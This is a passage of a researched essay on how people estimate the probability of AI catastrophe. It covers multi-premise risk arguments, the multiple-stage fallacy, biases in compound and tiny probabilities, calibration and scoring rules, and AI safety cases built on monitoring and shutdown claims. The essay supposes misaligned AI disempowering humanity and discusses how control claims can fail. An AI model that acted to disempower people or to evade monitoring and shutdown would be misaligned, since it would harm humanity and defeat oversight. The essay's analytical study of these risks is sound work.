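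Carlsmith had anticipated all three problems. He wrote that people might treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that the number of premises could affect the answer, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise was false. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also recast the argument with three premises: that building the systems becomes possible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he already knew the six-premise answer and admits he had grown used to thinking in those terms.

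He also warns that using fewer premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who gives the whole story 30% may never have noticed that it requires companies to deploy a dangerous system and everyone to fail to stop it afterwards. Splitting a stage in two is a useful check. If someone gives a stage 80% and then gives each of its halves 80%, the halves imply 64%, so at least one of the three estimates has to change.

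Some people have in effect tried this check on the whole argument. The superforecasters' survey asked whether their answers to the six premises implied a different figure from a direct estimate. The median of their direct estimates was 1%, five times the 0.2% in the table. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The gap in Bates's survey was tenfold.

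The direct estimate was higher each time, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the same gap would appear if people's direct estimates were too high.

### Adding up routes to disaster

A pessimist can misuse the chain rule in the opposite direction. If there are ten independent routes to disaster and each has a probability of 5%, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the correct probability for each route is 1%, the total is under 10%. Someone reluctant to assign less than 5% to any frightening possibility can reach an alarming total just by thinking of more possibilities.

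Soares objected to Carlsmith's report, arguing that survival, rather than catastrophe, should be the outcome that requires many things to go right. If someone never gives any stage a probability above 80%, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 26% at most when catastrophe requires six stages, but at 74% or more when survival does. The same caution produces a low or a high estimate depending on which outcome she divides into stages.

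A conjunctive argument requires every stage to hold, while a disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes. Which model fits AI depends on whether a disaster requires all of several safeguards to fail or just one. A realistic model probably needs both. Suppose each powerful AI system has three safeguards, each with an independent 20% chance of failing, and a disaster happens if all three fail on the same system. The chance of that is 0.8% for any one system. With twenty such systems, the chance of at least one disaster is about 15%.

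### How people judge compound events

Psychologists have found errors in both directions. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, returning each marble after it was drawn. Most preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which wins 48% of the time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, which wins 50% of the time. But they preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Their estimates seem to have stayed too close to the probability of a single draw, which makes a series of events that must all happen look too likely and an outcome that can happen in any of several ways look too unlikely.

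The best-known error of this kind is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

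Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second. Adding a condition more than tripled the average estimate, presumably because an invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine. Rewording a question can make this error less common. In a question about heart attacks, asking how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage, cut the error rate from 65% to 25%.

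An AI takeover story can have the same effect, since each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Listing the stages and multiplying their probabilities can help correct for this.

Listing possibilities can also raise an estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely various causes of death were for a randomly chosen American. The students gave natural causes an average probability of 58%, but when they considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when split into accidents, homicide and other causes. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, and that a more detailed description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.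 More than 90% of deaths in the United States are natural, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group, whose diagram omitted several major causes, should have attributed about 47% to that category to cover the missing causes, but gave it only 14%. For the same reason, forecasters who work from a list of six premises may neglect catastrophes that don't fit it.

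Dividing a question into parts does not always improve accuracy. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Multiplying helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the answers worse. The quantities had known values, so the result may not apply to the probability of an event that can happen only once.

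There is a little evidence from forecasting. Under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a comment by someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. The commenter said that the best forecasters there used this method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think it inaccurate. Kaufman had reasonably asked to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy, and a few recollections aren't enough. A proper test would compare staged and direct forecasts of many events whose outcomes are known.

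### A five-stage case for optimism

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply arguing that the review makes all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes.

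The review lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Training on human feedback makes them safe by default | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% |
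| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% |
| Even hostile AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog argued that he wasn't committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He wrote that Trump's early victories made his later ones likely, but that later attempts at alignment would still have a reasonable chance if the first ones failed.

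Harms replied that saying one has conditioned on a failure is easier than doing it. Several of the review's reasons for optimism about the third stage, such as the ability to shape an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, are really reasons for optimism about the second. The third stage applies only if that shaping has already failed. Harms also asked why the two stages were separate, since together they amount to a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. The product is the same either way, but someone who would readily give 70% for each stage might hesitate to give 91% for the two combined.

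Harms later added that he might have misread the second stage, because Bentham's Bulldog may have meant ordinary alignment methods in general. That reading would weaken some of Harms's criticisms of the second stage but increase its overlap with the third.

This criticism seems right. If training fails to make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard and that AI companies are careless. Suppose this evidence lowers the chance of finding better methods in time from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%. The risk then becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 7.8%, three times the original figure.

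Bentham's Bulldog had also defended his middling numbers by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a cautious estimate that doesn't depend on the details. Harms parodied this by arguing that to survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. If a forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 gives survival in that year a modest-sounding 99%, and does the same for every other year, the risk over the century comes to 63%. The parody works because the number of steps determines the result, regardless of any facts about AI.

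Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages omit, including people using an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8%. Adding it would bring his total to about 10%, so quoting the 2.6% as his estimate of all AI risk understates his view fourfold.

None of this shows that Harms, who is very pessimistic by his own account, is right. Someone who puts the risk at 90% once superintelligence exists has to believe that the four remaining protections would each fail with a typical probability of about 97%. That could be true if they all fail for the same reason, but the pessimist then has to argue for that reason, and listing the stages makes this need easier to see.

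### Safety cases

The same arithmetic applies when AI companies argue that a system is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument for that conclusion, in which evidence supports smaller claims that together support the main one. If the main claim needs twenty independent claims to be true, and each has a probability of 95%, the probability that all twenty are true is about 36%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components, including that monitoring would detect every such attack within a day. For illustration, they gave the evidence for the three main steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They multiplied these by the probabilities of the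 assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim, and got a confidence of about 20%. To be 95% confident in this claim, a company would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component, and a complete safety case would contain many more components.

These products assume that the components are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt. Monitoring and shutdown might depend on the same team and budget, so the two could fail together. A second method, the sum of doubts, doesn't require independence. The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false, however the claims are related. With seven components at 99.3%, the doubts add up to about 5%, so confidence in the whole is at least 95%. With twenty claims at 95%, the doubts add up to 100%, so the lower bound is zero. The probability that all twenty are true is 36% if they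 are independent, but otherwise it could be anywhere from zero, if there is always exactly one false claim, to 95%, if the claims are always all true or all false together.

Barrett and colleagues point out that multiplication also penalises thorough work. Each claim a company adds to its case carries some doubt and lowers the total score, so a careful case can score worse than a less detailed one that makes the same assumptions without stating them. A regulator who only required a high score would encourage companies to write less down. The inventors of the method Barrett and colleagues used suggest raising the score by hand to reward careful steps, but Barrett and colleagues worry that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

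A better way to raise confidence in a claim is to support it with several kinds of evidence, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. If two independent lines of evidence would each be enough to establish the claim, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound.

As with the particle collider, a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. If there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty claims is false, and the chance of serious harm is 1% in that case and zero otherwise, the overall risk is 0.64%. The company would still have to justify the 1% without relying on the safety case.

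## What calibration is and why it cannot be checked here

A weather forecaster who wants people to trust her probabilities can show them her record. She is well calibrated if it rained on about 10% of the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days when she gave 70%, and so on. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, writes the condition for perfect calibration as

P(the event happens | the forecast is p) = p

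for every value of p. This is a condition on a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't meet it or fail it. A good record on the whole set may also reveal little about any one member. Suppose an expert has given a 10% probability to 99 ordinary events, of which 10 happened, and also to an AI catastrophe by 2030. Depending on whether the catastrophe happens, her "10%" events will have happened either 10% or 11% of the time. She will look well calibrated in both cases, even if 0.1% or 90% would have been a far better estimate for the catastrophe.

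A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who gives a 20% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Someone who always gives heads a 50% chance because he can't tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases is calibrated, but 50% is wrong for every coin.

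The 20% forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that don't. Confidence is how close a person's forecasts are to 0% or 100%, whether or not the facts justify them. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happens, and it depends on both calibration and resolution.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast it is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

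Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, use a formula from 1973 that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Suppose three people forecast rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
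|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% on all 100 days (rain on 20) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Careful | 10% on 80 days (rain on 8); 60% on 20 days (rain on 12) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Bold | 0% on the same 80 days; 90% on the same 20 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.146 |

The calibration error compares each forecast with how often it rained on the days with that forecast. For the bold forecaster it is 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.026. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every forecaster. Resolution compares the frequency of rain in each group of days with the overall frequency. For both the careful and the bold forecaster it is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04.

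The bold forecaster is badly calibrated, since it rained on eight days when she thought rain was impossible. But she scores better than the steady forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated, because she is much better at picking out the rainy days.

She is also overconfident by a simpler measure. Her forecasts are on the right side of 50% on 84% of days, but her average confidence in the side she picks is 98%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

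### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating anything other than her true credence. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If her credence is p and she reports f, her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Her answer affects only the last term, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise.

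Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. Suppose a tournament scored forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. Someone with a credence of 10% would expect a score of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if she reported 10%, but only 0.1 if she reported zero. Since lower scores are better, she would have an incentive to report zero instead of her actual credence.

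The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The two rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought almost impossible. If she gave it 1%, her Brier score is 0.98, and if she gave it 0.001%, her Brier score is 1.00, which is barely worse. Her logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 11.5, or infinite if she gave it zero. For this reason Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for questions about cataclysms.

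### How many cases a test needs

Luck also affects how often events happen in a real record. Suppose events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time for a calibrated forecaster and 3% of the time for a miscalibrated one. By a standard formula, a test that catches the miscalibrated forecaster 80% of the time and wrongly fails the calibrated one 5% of the time needs about 240 independent cases.

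Even then, the decision depends on a handful of events. In 240 cases the calibrated forecaster should expect 2.4 events and the miscalibrated one 7.2. A judge who failed everyone with six or more would wrongly fail the calibrated forecaster 3.5% of the time, and would catch the miscalibrated one 73% of the time. (The formula is only approximate, because events come in whole numbers.)

Large probabilities are much easier to test than small ones. About 20 cases are enough to tell whether the events someone calls 10% likely happen 10% or 30% of the time, but telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 2,400 cases.

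The cases also have to be independent. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the Good Judgment Project, but they covered only 344 questions. If an event happens, everyone who gave it 1% is surprised at once, so asking more people doesn't replace asking more questions. Two hundred and forty questions about AI might amount to far fewer independent cases, because many of the answers depend on how fast the technology improves.

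### A single question about catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe by some date and another gives 1%. If the date passes safely, the first forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99. The Bayes factor for the first forecaster over the second is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put 48% of her trust in the first and 52% in the second. It would take 31 such questions, all independent and with safe outcomes, to raise her trust in the second to 95%.

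Safe outcomes are much stronger evidence against an estimate near 100% than against a low one. If one person gave extinction by a fixed date a 99.99% probability, another gave it 10%, and people were still alive after that date, the likelihood ratio would be 9,000 to 1 in favour of the second person. But a safe outcome does little to distinguish an estimate of 10% from one of 1%, or 1% from 0.01%.

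A catastrophe that left people alive to compare forecasts would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of ten to one in the pessimist's favor. Tetlock and colleagues show how much a single event can affect a ranking. In 1997, 34 forecasters estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had started within the first ten years, the specialists' score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The logarithmic score would also have reversed the ranking, and by a larger margin.

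A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if humans survive. The Brier score is then no longer proper, meaning that forecasters no longer get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster with a credence of p who reports f has an expected score of (1 − p)f². Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cared only about her place in a tournament would report zero risk of extinction, whatever she believed.

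### Why nobody can score the spread

An estimate that assigns probabilities to different levels of risk is even harder to check. The expert who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30% and a colleague who is sure it is 16% both have a credence of 16%, so both get a Brier score of 0.03 if there is no catastrophe and 0.71 if there is.

A judge might try to account for the spread by averaging the Brier scores for 2% and 30%. Whatever happened, the expert's score would then be worse than her colleague's by 0.0196, which is the variance of her distribution (the square of its 14-point standard deviation). She would do better to pretend she was sure of 16%. Designers of machine-learning systems have tried to correct this by adding a penalty for narrow spreads, but if the penalty is too large, exaggerating one's doubts becomes the best strategy.

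Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a general solution and proved that a large class of rules can't provide one. In their setting, a person reports a whole distribution over the possible probabilities, and then an event either happens or doesn't. Their theorem is that no scoring rule is proper if it meets either of two conditions:

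- The score changes almost continuously with the report, and one report scores better than another exactly when its average probability for the actual outcome is higher.
- For some outcome, a report scores better than another even though its average probability for that outcome is lower, and the rule doesn't treat mistakes about one outcome as much more costly than mistakes about another. Many rules that penalise narrow spreads fit this description.

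The theorem seems slightly too strong in the first case. If a judge ignores the spread and applies the ordinary Brier score to the average, the rule meets the first condition and is proper, because no report has a better expected score than an honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because every other distribution with the same average has the same expected score.

Bengs and colleagues note that their conditions don't cover every possible rule, but a short argument shows that none can be strictly proper. Write m for the average of a person's distribution, and L(R, outcome) for the score she gets if she reports the distribution R. Her expected score is

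m × L(R, event) + (1 − m) × L(R, no event)

This formula does not include her spread. Two people with the same average but different spreads therefore expect the same score from every report they could make. Any report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no scoring rule can make honest reporting the only best choice for both.

Seeing two outcomes produced by the same unknown probability would help a judge check a forecaster's uncertainty about that probability. Johnson and colleagues prove that a forecaster who is calibrated about pairs of independent outcomes also has the right average and variance for the unknown probability. They let the forecaster see one outcome before she predicts the other, which helps her only if she didn't already know the probability. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another thinks it is equally likely to land heads 90% or 10% of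 the time. Both give heads 50% on the first toss. But the first person gives two heads in a row 25%, while the second gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%. After seeing one head, the second person raises her probability of another to 82%, and the first stays at 50%. Over many such coins, a judge could find out whose range of probabilities was right.

The need for repeated outcomes seems unavoidable. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach from pairs to larger groups of outcomes, but its main stated limitation is that every case needs several independent outcomes. Researchers can get these by asking several people to label the same image. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a series of ordinary accidents. The two people with Beta distributions gave the same probability of an accident at the next release, but 53% and 63% for at least one accident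 in ten releases, so a judge could test their spreads on many series of ten releases. Testing a spread for human extinction this way would require many pairs of worlds, with the same unknown risk in both worlds of each pair.

Hoarau proposes a weaker test that needs only one outcome per case. It checks whether a forecaster's averages are as reliable when she reports a wide spread as when she reports a narrow one. This could expose someone who is miscalibrated only when she feels sure. But Hoarau proves that if a forecaster passes, her spreads carry no information about the outcomes beyond what her averages contain. A forecaster with well-calibrated averages could attach a random spread to each one and still pass.

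### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

Nobody can test an estimate of AI catastrophe directly, so we might judge it by the forecaster's record on other questions. This makes sense if calibration carries over from one subject to another, and there is some evidence that it does. Moore and colleagues studied forecasters who predicted hundreds of world events, and on average the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved people's overconfidence over the following year, and forecasters who received training and worked in teams were overconfident by just 1 point.

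But those forecasters had advantages that people forecasting AI catastrophe lack. They received regular feedback, unlike the political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who were persistently overconfident. They were also trained to start with how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and people disagree about which other events are similar. Moore and colleagues mention two earlier training experiments in which the benefits faded with time and carried over only partly to other tasks.

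Small average errors also matter more for rare events. Overconfidence of 3 percentage points makes little difference to a forecast of 60%, but if events that someone gives a 1% chance happen 4% of the time, her estimates are too low by a factor of four. Moore and colleagues found that overconfidence was greatest in the most confident forecasts, and an estimate of 1% is a very confident forecast that something won't happen.

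### Forecasts 25 years ahead

There are few good records of long-range forecasts on any subject. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and that others depend on information nobody can now obtain. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and was slightly too high. It is harder to check a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, because this could refer to a single demonstration or to routine service.

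Tetlock and colleagues have some of the best evidence. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those who took part in 1997 also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. By 2022 it was possible to score all the answers:

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
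|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear proliferation, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Border changes, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Border changes, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others mainly because they were better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Accuracy declined as the forecasts reached further ahead, and faster for borders than for proliferation. But the calibration errors were small in every group, which gives some hope that forecasters can stay calibrated over long periods.

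It is less encouraging for estimates of rare events. A calibration error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between forecasts and frequencies, which could be the difference between 1% and 5%. The answer sheet also offered only multiples of 10%, and respondents were instructed to round anything below 5% to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero, and estimates of 4% can no longer be distinguished from estimates of one in a million.

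On average, people overestimated the risk of proliferation but underestimated the risk of border changes. Someone who had learned from the proliferation questions to lower her estimates would have done worse on the border questions.

Someone with a good record on five-year estimates could still give 25-year estimates that are too low. A risk that stays constant at 10% every five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would require. They may have expected the risk to fall, or they may not have adjusted enough for the longer period.

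Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about such results. Sceptics argue that tiny events nobody can detect in advance can change the course of history, and that apparent successes over long periods are probably luck. Optimists reply that some things change slowly and for known reasons. A structural engineer can't predict the day a house will slide down a hill, but she can use the slope, the soil and the foundations to estimate how quickly the risk grows.

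The proliferation results favour the optimists, but the study included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and participants had about a minute for each country. AI catastrophe also looks harder to forecast than the slow-moving events in the study, which were rare but had happened before. Proliferation specialists had seen other countries build nuclear weapons, and engineers have seen other houses slide down hills, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Even for artificial general intelligence, which could at least arrive before any catastrophe, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

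Nuclear war is probably a closer comparison than proliferation, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. The proliferation specialists, who had the better record over 25 years, gave an average probability of 29% for the use of a nuclear weapon within 50 years and 40% within 100 years. The others gave 30% and 42%. These estimates are so close that giving the specialists more weight would not narrow the range, even if their skill did carry over to these forecasts.

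A forecaster's record can still be a reason to distrust her. If events she gives a 1% chance happen 10% of the time on ordinary questions, about 30 independent cases will usually be enough to reveal the problem, and nobody should then take her 1% for AI catastrophe at face value.

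## How people judge very small probabilities

A forecaster's estimate of 1% may also depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for its 2022 tournament. When the institute asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

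The institute then gave people from the same group examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate the chance of each disaster by filling in X in "1-in-X". Their median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before.

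The percentages had seemed reliable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a separate survey of 395 Americans, who also gave a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years. They gave 1% for 50 years and 20% for 500, not far from the 2.5% and 23% that a constant risk of 5% per century would imply, and they were fairly confident in their answers. An estimate can therefore be unstable even when two groups agree on it and one of them gives plausible answers for several periods.

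### Percentages, odds and examples

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so either could explain the drop. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or already has in mind. Odds remind people of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes, but percentages may act as an anchor too, since people rarely use them for anything below 1%.

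The response scale seems to affect how people estimate small probabilities. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates. Showing them comparison risks didn't reduce this effect, but it did reduce the worst overestimates of rare events.

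In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when the institute removed the lowest-probability examples from the list in its survey, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and taken the number from the question. Karger also recalled that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

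Comparisons can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for deaths from lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000.

As of that interview, the institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a factor a thousand times smaller would reduce the experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI to 0.005%.

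Multiple-choice questions can hide differences between small probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares. The survey's lowest option was "Under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% and someone who put it at one in a billion would have chosen the same answer.

### Before and after someone asks

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes two opposite errors. People usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but when asked to think about such an event, they give it too much weight. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking the question changes the judgement the researcher wants to measure.

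A person might therefore make no plans for an AI catastrophe, then tell a pollster that there is a 2% chance of one. She may not have thought about the risk before the pollster called, so we can't infer from her lack of plans that she had dismissed it, or from her answer that she had been worried about it.

People make similar errors about familiar dangers. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked participants how often people die from various causes. Participants overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of some causes relative to equally common ones, partly because some deaths are more memorable or get more exposure.

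According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A reader replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, this rule would add caution to estimates that are often already too high. The institute planned to test the best forecasters on tiny probabilities in simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answers.

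### The end of the scale

If the right answer is 0.1%, a mistaken answer can be too high by almost 100 percentage points but too low by only a tenth of a point. If nine people answer 0.1% and one carelessly answers 10%, their average is about 1.1%. Han and Budescu (2022) call this lopsidedness the "end-of-scale effect" in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. It pulls estimates towards 50% from both ends.

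People also move their estimates towards the middle of the scale when they feel ignorant about a subject. Titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Scientists' best figure is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's estimate about 700 times too high.

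Ed raised his tiny estimate without asking anything about volcanoes. Ord and colleagues also raise tiny estimates, but only after asking how likely disaster would be if the argument behind the estimate failed.

Psychologists often describe the pull towards the middle with a straight line in log odds. If p is the probability a person would give without the distortion and r is the one she reports, then

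log(r / (1 − r)) = γ × log(p / (1 − p)) + τ

The slope γ measures how much she compresses the scale, and τ moves all her answers up or down. If τ is zero, her reported odds are the undistorted odds raised to the power γ.

If the slope is 0.6 and the undistorted probability is 0.1%, the odds are 1/999, and their natural logarithm is −6.91. Multiplying the logarithm by the slope gives −4.14, which corresponds to odds of about 1/63, or a reported probability of 1.6%.

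| Undistorted probability | Reported with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 94% |

Recalibration reverses the distortion. With τ at zero, a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, turns the 1.6% back into 0.1%. The result depends heavily on the original slope. A reported 10% becomes 6% if that slope was 0.8, 2.5% if it was 0.6, and 0.4% if it was 0.4.

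Compression probably doesn't fully explain the public's answers. Turning 1 in 15 million into 5% would take a slope of about 0.18. With that slope, people would also report a 10% probability as 40%, which is hard to believe.

Some forecasts should be made less extreme. Han and Budescu analysed economic forecasts that experts had made for the European Central Bank, and calculated which slope would have most improved each one. The median slope was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment. Both medians are below 1, so more than half of those forecasts should have been less extreme. These experts were dividing their probability among ranges of values, not judging rare disasters, but their results suggest that a slope calculated for one kind of question may not suit another.

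### From 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10

AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. Titotal reports that their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billionfold difference, and suggests eight reasons why such estimates vary so much.

Some of these reasons could produce real disagreement. One is that the available data are a poor guide to extinction, so people have to extrapolate, and they can reasonably do so in different ways. Titotal uses the example of terrorism, where researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks. Extending the trend to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, but a slight downward curve in the trend would make the answer at least 1,000 times lower. For AI there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve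 systems much weaker than the ones people fear. When an argument has several stages, small disagreements about each stage can also compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion.

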